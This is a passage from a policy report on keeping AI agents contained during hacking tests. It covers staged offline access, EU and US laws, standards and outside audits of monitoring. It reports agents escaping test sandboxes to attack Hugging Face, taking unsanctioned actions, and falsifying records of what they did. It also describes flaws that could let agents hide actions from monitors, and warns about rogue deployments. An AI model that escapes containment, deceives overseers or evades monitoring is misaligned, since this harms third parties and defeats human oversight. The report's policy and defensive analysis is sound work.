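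UNN notes that it is too early to know how OpenAI's method compares with letting models use the open internet. Stored content also does not contain a model by itself. The September model got out of OpenAI's offline world, so the isolation has to be sound however good the stored content is.

Under staged access, testers postpone the questions that need a live connection. A tester could begin offline, move on to stored and simulated websites, then allow connections to a few approved addresses, and allow wider internet access only if a particular question requires it. OpenAI resumed its paused research jobs in a similar way after July.

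According to AISI's July figures, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 connected runs. If AISI had done 100 of those runs offline and connected only the last 22, the same rate would have produced about two connected runs with unsanctioned actions instead of ten. AISI might also have noticed its faulty prompt during the offline runs and corrected it before the connected ones.

Under staged access, good behaviour at one stage doesn't guarantee good behaviour at the next, especially if the model can tell the stages apart. A tester who opens a connection therefore still needs monitoring that can block an action before it takes effect, which AISI's test lacked.

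### Which models are "cyber-capable"?

None of the three recommendations defines "cyber-capable". InfoCom takes it to mean able to find and exploit software flaws, and Reuters describes systems "capable of carrying out cyberattacks". Both descriptions cover a wide range, from a model that can repeat a well-known attack to one that can break into a hardened operating system.

A strict definition of "cyber-capable", such as having completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, would miss cases that have already happened. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, yet an early version of it broke into a real system in January. A definition that included every model able to exploit a simple flaw would cover most of the agents that companies now sell. Any definition based on ability also has the same circularity as capability thresholds.

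In tests, a developer can avoid this problem simply by treating a model as cyber-capable whenever it is about to give the model a hacking task, and keeping it offline from the first run. The hacking task itself would then trigger the signatories' default. Some weak models would be offline unnecessarily, but most hacking tests lose little by running offline.

The same presumption could apply in training whenever an agent can run code. It would need to, because the September model was practising an information search, not hacking. OpenAI's rule avoids the definition by covering all frontier training, but "frontier" is also imprecise, and the rule leaves out weaker models.

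### Disconnecting models after release

The first recommendation covers organisations that deploy cyber-capable models as well as those that test them, and a presumption of keeping models offline would be far too broad for those already in use. A coding assistant that can fix security flaws can usually find them too. Offline, it could not look up current documentation or work with a company's online systems. A personal assistant that books travel would be almost useless offline.

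Disconnection could also hurt defenders. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies warned in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that there was limited time to protect services such as hospitals and water treatment plants from attackers using AI. The companies proposed that AI developers give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A defender responding to a live attack usually needs a tool that can access connected systems. These companies sell the models they want defenders to use, but defenders still need such tools.

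A model can do some defensive work offline, such as searching a copy of a program's source code for flaws, and a person can then send the repairs to the software's maker. An offline default would therefore slow the kind of work that GPT-6 Cyber did on the Linux kernel, but would not stop it.

There is also less reason to disconnect a released model. Its refusals and filters are on, its developer has already tested it, and most customers never ask it to attack anyone. Much risk remains, particularly when the model works as an agent for hours without supervision. Limiting its permissions addresses that risk with less disruption than disconnecting it, and the signatories themselves call for such limits on connected models. Their case for offline testing is strongest when a model's refusals have been reduced, and if the default were to become a rule, it would be sensible to start with those tests.

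### When the default would end

The signatories want the default to last until an international body has written standards for connected testing. The letter has no legal force, and no such body exists. If governments never create one, offline testing could remain the default indefinitely, or developers could decide for themselves that their methods are good enough. OpenAI's policy also lacks a clear end point. The company will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that it hasn't explained what those safeguards would look like.

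Anthropic started restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and so a few days before the letter appeared. Anthropic's August conditions for outside testers had already made an offline sandbox the default. OpenAI said it made its change because of its own incidents, so the letter may have had little influence on either company.

In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already raised the idea of a "technology stability board" with other G7 countries. Four days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, which suggests that Brussels saw little need for a new body.

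Reuters also reported that on 11 October the Trump administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving AISI early access to their models. AISI can therefore test unreleased models again. It already requires testers to justify each internet connection, which is close to what the signatories want. AISI and developers don't need an international standard to start a test offline and write down why a later run should be connected.

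## What the law requires, and from which moment

In early December 2026, no major law in the European Union (EU), the United States or Britain expressly required a developer to isolate a model before testing its ability to hack. Some laws come close by requiring developers to manage risks that arise during development, to follow a safety policy they have published, or to report incidents. How much these duties help outsiders depends on when they begin, whether they cover tests before release, and whether they require a specific control or only a policy or a report.

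| Law or measure | Status in early December 2026 | When the duty begins | Covers tests before release? | Demands a specific control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | When the developer knows that training will pass a set amount of computing | Probably, but research before release is exempt | No, only adequate security and mitigation |
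| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; most relevant developers have signed | During development | Yes | Mainly a policy, with some security measures |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | When the company and its model reach set sizes | Internal use, yes; tests, if the company's policy covers them | No, a policy and reports |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | State audit framework signed in September | When an audit takes place | Depends on the audit | No, rules about auditing |
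| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 | Depends on the company's policy | No, a policy and reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits not yet due | 2028 for audits | Depends on the audit | No, an audit |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Rules due 90 days after enactment | Ability to stop a model, perhaps; incidents in tests, no | Yes, the means to stop a model |
| FRONTIER Act | In the House, under revision | One year after enactment | Internal use, yes; tests, indirectly | No, a policy, audits and reports |
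| Senate duty of care | No agreed bill | Probably when the company designs a product | Unclear | No, reasonable precautions |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Confirmed in September | No new duty | Possibly | No |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September | No legal duty | Only by choice | No, auditors |
| United Kingdom | No law on frontier models | No legal duty | Only by agreement | No |

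### When a developer's duties begin in the EU

The AI Act applies earlier in a model's development than any other law in force. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model has this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can calculate this total from its training plan. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This duty can therefore begin before anyone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities, which avoids the circularity of a threshold that depends on the results of those tests.

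Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to a summary by Nemko Digital, a compliance firm. The cybersecurity duty mostly concerns protecting the model's weights. The duty to mitigate is more useful to outsiders, because it covers risks "that may stem from the development" of a model. A hacking test is part of development, and a badly isolated one is an obvious source of risk.

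However, another part of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers to common questions, also lists research, development and prototyping among the exemptions. Taken literally, these exemptions would cover most of the tests in which a developer first discovers a dangerous ability.

There are good arguments for a narrower exemption. The Act's introductory recitals state that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warned companies that a model they never release may still fall under the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said that the Act covers the whole development cycle of AI models,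 according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. Her statement suggests how the Commission will use its powers, but the EU's courts would make the final decision on what the Act covers.

The law might treat the two models in the Hugging Face breach differently. An exemption for work before release is a poor defence for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a commercial product. But if the exemption covers the research prototype for as long as it stays inside the company, the law is weakest for the models that outsiders know least about.

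The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The July testing doesn't fit that definition well, because it reached the real world through a misconfigured machine.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers a way to show that they comply with Article 55. Its safety and security chapter is the most relevant to testing. Before release, signatories must write a safety framework that includes triggers for evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also decide whether the risks they have identified are acceptable before they continue with development or deployment.

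This is a stage trigger, and it applies early enough to help. The Code also suggests events that could prompt a lighter evaluation, such as reaching a given amount of training compute, entering a new stage of development or giving the model new tools. The last is close to an activity trigger, and a developer that took it seriously would stop to think before connecting an untested model to a command line.

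But the event prompts an evaluation, and if that evaluation is a hacking test, running it is the risky activity. The Code requires some specific security measures, including sandboxes, but mainly to prevent a model from copying its own weights out of the company's systems. A sandbox could do that and still let an agent send attack commands to a third party's server. The Code lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that signatories must manage, so a good framework would cover both escaping weights and outbound attacks. The Code lets the company choose which barriers to use.

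### The Commission's first use of its powers

The duties under Article 55 have applied to developers selling models in the EU since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. All the known containment failures from January to July 2026 fell between those dates, when the Commission could only hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers.

The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, although this has little effect on a model that was never released.

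The Commission first used these powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) put the number of companies at more than 30 and described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

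The safety inquiry covers fewer companies than the total suggests. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work. That guidance could matter more than the questions, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had breaches during external testing.

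The European Commission has no detailed rules for agents yet. In its answers to common questions, it calls its thinking on agents preliminary and says a recent call for tenders includes work on evaluating their safety and security. The 2026 amendments to the Act don't change this. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, they postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But those rules cover uses such as sorting job applications, and the duties for the most advanced models stayed in place.

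### State laws that enforce a company's own policy

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

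Unlike many earlier proposals, the law applies to models before release, but the company's own policy determines what the company must do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law with GPT-5.3-Codex. If a company promises two independent barriers around its hacking tests and builds only one, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the company has promised nothing about its tests, as in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the state has much less to enforce.

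This gives companies a reason to write vague policies, because a vague promise is harder to break. Public embarrassment may limit that, and a company still has to address every subject on the law's list. But the list doesn't include containment of a dangerous-capability test as a separate subject.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's model of requiring a published policy and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Faster reports could help other potential victims, but neither deadline requires developers to check their test machines before an incident.

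Audits are the newest part of state law. On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that created the first state framework for independent AI auditing, according to the newsletter AI Central. The description fits SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover independent verification and AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

An auditor could have found some of the faults behind the 2026 breaches. Asking Anthropic and Irregular for proof that their machines were offline would have uncovered the misunderstanding between them. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its published policy would have no reason to ask, unless the policy covered outside tests. A yearly audit could also miss an environment set up in March and dismantled in May. Audits are therefore better suited to checking that a company verifies its isolation before each test than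 to verifying the isolation directly.

### Would the July breach have counted as an incident?

Reporting rules depend on the definition of an incident, and several definitions fit the July Hugging Face breach badly. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt in the breach. Another part of the definition covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the breach was far below those thresholds.

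Deception is the remaining possible ground for reporting. A Californian developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Wijk and colleagues found agents falsifying parts of the record of their actions, which is arguably reportable. SB 53 excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but that exclusion shouldn't apply here because ExploitGym was a test of hacking. It is much less certain that a small amount of falsification materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

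The EU's rules are broader, because signatories of the Code of Practice must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models even if nobody was injured. The first report is due within five days. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act.

The reporting period also starts only when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic found its January breach only in August, so a 15-day rule would have given it until late August or September to report. A developer that doesn't monitor its tests may never have anything to report. Reporting duties therefore need to come with a monitoring duty, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly impose one for tests.

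### The AI Kill Switch Act and its exception for tests

Of the federal bills, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to requiring a specific test control. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write the first rules. These would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. OpenAI voluntarily built such a tool after July, and the bill would have made something like it compulsory.

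The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing to develop that system would cost more than $100 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets this as covering only models offered to third parties. The bill could also be read more broadly, because its definition of a covered *system* mentions only the cost of computing. A company that qualifies through its commercial products might therefore also need a way to stop its unreleased models. If the sponsors intend this, they could add a sentence to the bill to make it clear.

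The part on incidents covers tests less well. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days, and the department could then order a shutdown. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test, so the exception seems to cover their attack. Broadband Breakfast raised the same doubt in November.

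A lawyer for the government could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment is no longer controlled once agents have escaped it. That result would be sensible, but the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could reply that its test was still structured after its isolation failed.

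The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before the public knew that OpenAI was involved in the breach. Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. This timing helps explain the problem, because the drafters probably had in mind testers who deliberately tempt a model to resist shutdown, and it would make little sense to treat every such experiment as a national emergency. A better exception would cover behaviour that stays inside the test environment and end as soon as the model reaches an outside system.

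Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year because models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be in a stronger position to do so, since House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November.

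### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a better definition of an incident. The bill treats loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt, with no general exception for tests. Its rule on deception excludes evaluations only if they are designed to elicit deception. The Hugging Face breach would very probably count as a critical safety incident.

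The bill otherwise resembles SB 53. A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the decision to use a model internally. The duty would begin a year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer first became large enough, whichever came later. If Congress had passed the bill on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, the company would have had until July 2027 to comply.

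Under the bill, giving a model to an outside firm doesn't count as deploying it if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving an unreleased model to Irregular would not trigger the duties attached to deployment. This exclusion is reasonable, since developers shouldn't need the paperwork of a public launch to have a model evaluated externally, but the bill doesn't replace those duties with controls suited to a test. Its explicit cybersecurity requirement is about protecting model weights from theft or alteration.

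The Commerce Department could fill the gap by requiring developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they isolate hacking tests, including those run by contractors. Under the bill, the department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and would review them at least once a year. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the department could issue an emergency order to suspend development or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Few containment failures would meet that standard before they caused damage.

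Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was reworking it in November and might advance it without her Republican partner, Rep. Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, whereas the version introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

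That difference could determine whether the bill improves protection. A federal law with a vague policy requirement would be a step backwards if it prevented California from writing a precise rule on test environments.

### A duty of care and other federal proposals

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a more general approach. Companies would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government might also get the power to block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in court. Another idea would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*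 (2026).

A duty of care has an advantage for testing because it can apply to situations that nobody foresaw when writing the law. A court could easily conclude that a reasonable developer checks whether its machines are offline before it runs attack software. But the proposal is about products, and an unreleased prototype in a test may not be one. The power to block a release would come too late to prevent harm during a test. Reuters also couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable".

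Two proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Liability would avoid arguments about whether a test is a deployment, provided the final wording covered agents under test. Victims would still have to notice a breach and trace it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is at the other extreme. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. This trigger comes early enough to prevent many dangerous tests, but it would also prevent most of the research. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar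 introduced the Senate and House versions in September, and both are in committee.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, admit registered outside evaluators and report major incidents. The government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts points out that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. The draft contains useful duties, but its strongest power, to seek a halt, would have been very hard to use against any of the tests that went wrong in 2026, including Anthropic's.

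None of these proposals is close to becoming law. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Donald Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new AI rules because existing powers were adequate.

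Existing law covers some of this conduct. American and British laws against hacking apply to AI companies, but they were written for people who intend to get into a system without permission. They don't fit well when a developer's agent attacks a third party's system against the developer's wishes. A victim could sue for negligence, but only after the damage has happened.

### The White House accord, the FTC and Britain

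The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September has no legal force. It focuses on internal and external auditors who assess safety, according to AP, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. A company could choose whether to have those auditors examine its test environments.

An earlier executive order, from 2 June, asked companies to voluntarily help measure their models' cyber abilities and to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Release is a poor trigger here too, because the 30 days would never have started for the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

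The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC could act against a company that misled the public about its safety measures, for example by describing a connected environment as isolated. It has no rule on how to contain a model under test, and the inquiry doesn't create one.

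Britain has no law on frontier models, although its government tester, AISI, is the most experienced. AISI examines unreleased models by agreement with developers, and its requirement to justify each internet connection applies to its own tests. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. For now, a British developer whose test went wrong would answer under general laws, such as those on negligence and data protection.

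### The criticism that lawmakers are fixing the wrong thing

AI Central argued in September that the remedies under discussion had little to do with the cause of the Hugging Face breach. The newsletter compared the Senate's duty of care, OpenAI's call for national standards and audits, and Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators. In its view, all three concerned how companies organise themselves and which products they may sell, not "sandboxing architecture, infrastructure vulnerability management, or the protocols governing capability evaluations".

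The legal texts largely support this. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act mention the security of model weights but not the isolation of a hacking test. The AI Kill Switch Act does concern engineering, but it deals with stopping a model and makes an exception for incidents in tests.

AI Central goes further and questions the companies' motives. It argues that large laboratories can afford lawyers and auditors, while developers who publish their models' weights can't host embedded evaluators. The suspicion that regulation would disadvantage smaller rivals is overstated for the bills, because most of the duties in them start at hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI. A company may also sincerely want regulation that suits it. But the companies did have an interest in steering attention away from their own engineering mistakes, and rules about audits and incident reports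 are less embarrassing than a rule that test machines must be offline.

Process can also improve engineering. A law that made a named executive responsible for every hacking test might have changed the decision of OpenAI's responders on 27 June to let the run continue, which no sandbox design would have done. Several of the failures in 2026 were failures of process, though the critics are right that process is not enough.

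A coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Common Cause, made a different complaint in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, and called for more examination of models before companies use them internally. Their complaint concerns the main weakness of the state laws, which let each company write the policy it must obey, but leaves open how much technical detail belongs in a statute.

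### The case for leaving the engineering to standards

Legislators have a good reason not to specify sandbox design. If Congress had passed a law in June 2026 requiring a sandbox without a direct internet connection, OpenAI's July test would have complied. A law passed after the breach might have required two layers of network isolation, but testing a stronger model might one day require three layers or a physical gap.

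Legislators can't revise a statute as quickly as OpenAI's models moved from High to Critical, and the American rules on dangerous pathogens took years to become more proportionate. A detailed law could even make tests less safe if a company treated compliance with an outdated list as proof that it had done enough.

The usual solution is to put the aim in the law and the method in a standard that experts can update. The EU has done roughly this with Article 55 and the Code of Practice, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly review of minimum requirements would work similarly. The Stop Rogue AI Act is the most direct attempt among the federal bills. According to Crowell & Moring, it would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for using agents securely, with several levels of security. A company testing an agent could follow the same standards, though the bill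 seems to be written for ordinary users of agents.

But this division of labour works only if the law imposes a duty during testing. Engineers can't decide whether an unreleased prototype counts as a product, or whether a breach in a test is a reportable incident. If the statute exempts testing, a company can ignore even an excellent standard until the model is nearly finished.

A short provision could cover most of what the law needs to require. Before anyone gives a model with reduced refusals the tools to attack computer systems, the developer would have to verify that the model can't reach systems outside the test. The developer would also have to monitor the run and be able to stop it. The same duties would apply when a contractor runs the test, and any contact with an outside system would be reportable. A test that needs an internet connection would require a written justification and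 live monitoring that can block an attack. The provision wouldn't name specific technologies such as virtual machines or data diodes, so it wouldn't go out of date when engineers found something better.

Legislators would still have to define "reduced refusals", and a rule limited to attack tools would miss runs like OpenAI's in September. They could cover such runs by applying the duty whenever a frontier model can run code in training or testing, but that would mean regulating far more research. They could instead start with hacking tests, where the danger is clearest and most of the known breaches happened, and let a regulator extend the rule.

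## Technical standards and outside checks

A law can leave the engineering details to a technical standard only if a suitable one exists. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no recognised standard for containing an AI agent during a hacking test. The nearest equivalents are voluntary guidance and general security standards, which mostly deal with protecting an organisation from attackers.

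### What the standards bodies offer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and companies may use voluntarily. It covers isolation, access limits, monitoring and incident response, and one entry describes an isolated environment for running suspicious programs. Agencies choose the controls for each system by estimating beforehand how much damage a breach would do. The catalogue supports the critics who called the missing safeguards ordinary, but its entry on suspicious programs is mainly about things like malicious email attachments, not an AI agent that spends hours trying to escape.

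In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure agents, with replies due by 9 March. CAISI said the replies might inform technical guidelines, but its notice imposed no requirements (Federal Register, 2026).

Four months before the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). An agent in a hacking test has permission to use its machine and attack a target, so an incident team looking for unauthorised users could miss it. Other respondents wanted tests designed for agents and a shared database of AI vulnerabilities.

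Outside auditors can certify a company against two international standards. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, includes a control for separating development, test and production environments. This mostly protects the company's own systems and data. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, requires a company to assess its own risks and choose controls to match. Neither has a specific rule for hacking tests.

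The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025. These include separate development environments, partly to keep training data private. The European committees CEN and CENELEC are working on standards for the AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes voluntary guidance on assessing dangerous capabilities.

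AISI has come closest to covering containment. In August 2025 it released a toolkit for sandboxing agents during tests, which classifies isolation by the agent's tools, the host machine and the network, so testers can see which of these they have left open. In AISI's own July 2026 test, the host was well protected, but AISI knew the network was open. A standard would also have to specify when an open network is acceptable.

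| Document or body | Status | Covers containment during tests? | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Compulsory for US federal systems, voluntary for companies | Partly, through general controls | Expected harm from a breach of the system |
| CAISI's request on agents | Request for information | No requirements | None |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Certifiable standards | Indirectly | A company's decision to seek certification |
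| ETSI's AI requirements | Published specification | Partly, through separate environments | A company's decision to adopt them |
| CEN and CENELEC | Largely in preparation | Not their main subject | High-risk uses under the AI Act |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry guidance | Not as a requirement | None |
| AISI's sandboxing toolkit | Free software and guidance | Yes | None |

### RAND's five levels and the problem of theft

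AI developers already have a framework for graded security requirements, but it addresses the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
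| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND also recommends specific measures, but defining each level by the attacker means the level keeps its meaning when the best measures change.

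Every level, though, is meant to protect the model from theft. In a containment failure, the model is the attacker, and it can do harm without its weights being copied. If the weights take up one terabyte and the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. A 10-kilobyte attack program would get out in a hundredth of a second. So a limit that makes theft very difficult may not slow an attack on an outsider at all.

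Some of RAND's measures would still help. Level 3 deals with insiders, and the specialists at Black Hat recommended treating an agent as an insider threat.

A similar scale could grade test environments by the agents they can hold. The lowest level would hold an agent that only uses connections someone has left open, a middle level would hold one that can exploit published flaws, and the highest would hold a large group of agents that can discover new flaws. Irregular's misconfigured environments would have failed even the lowest level, while OpenAI's July environment failed against a threat close to the highest level. To choose a level, testers would still have to guess how capable a new model is, so they would need to start with a high one, as the scientists at Asilomar did.

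### Who checks the controls before a test?

The organisation running a test usually checks its own controls. For example, Anthropic's August conditions leave the check before each test to the outside tester. *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, an article from the compliance firm Captain Compliance, gives further details. The tester should inspect the sandbox's configuration before letting the model try to escape. The only permitted connection is the one needed to reach the model, and the credentials for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends especially thorough checks before a programme of hundreds or thousands of runs.

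Anthropic also searched the records of its internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking out of one of the company's own sandboxes to reach an unauthorised outside resource, but it did find several configuration faults that models had exploited. Someone therefore still needs to check tests that a company runs in-house.

Much of this checking could be automatic. Before each run, a program on the test machine would try to reach outside addresses, and the run would not start if the program succeeded. This would probably have caught the open connections at Irregular, but not the unknown flaws that let OpenAI's models out.

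Outside inspectors can't realistically examine every test. Suppose 2% of a developer's test environments have a faulty network setting. An inspector who examines 30 at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one fault, and would need to examine 149 for a 95% chance. Even then, most of the faulty environments could remain in use. Inspectors would do more good by testing the automatic check and confirming that staff can't skip it.

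### What METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring

Last summer, from 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each send one researcher to look for weaknesses in its monitoring system. This was separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site and supplied devices that never left the premises.

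The two organisations found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and another could have let OpenAI's coding agents act with the full permissions of the people using them. OpenAI told the organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The researchers' findings show that an agent trying to evade the monitor would be a harder test than OpenAI's replay of the July attack. They don't show that the later system is weak, because the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July and OpenAI was already expanding it. Two visitors found problems this serious in three weeks, which is a good argument for having outsiders attack a control before anyone relies on it.

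OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions. There are good reasons to keep the details of an unfixed flaw secret, but reviewers could still return to test the fixes and publish whether each one worked. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring, according to an announcement that thezvi quotes.

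### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and sees more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

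Some outsiders had looked at such risks before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used information from participating developers to assess whether their internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity. The warning was correct in general terms, but the report did not assess any particular test environment.

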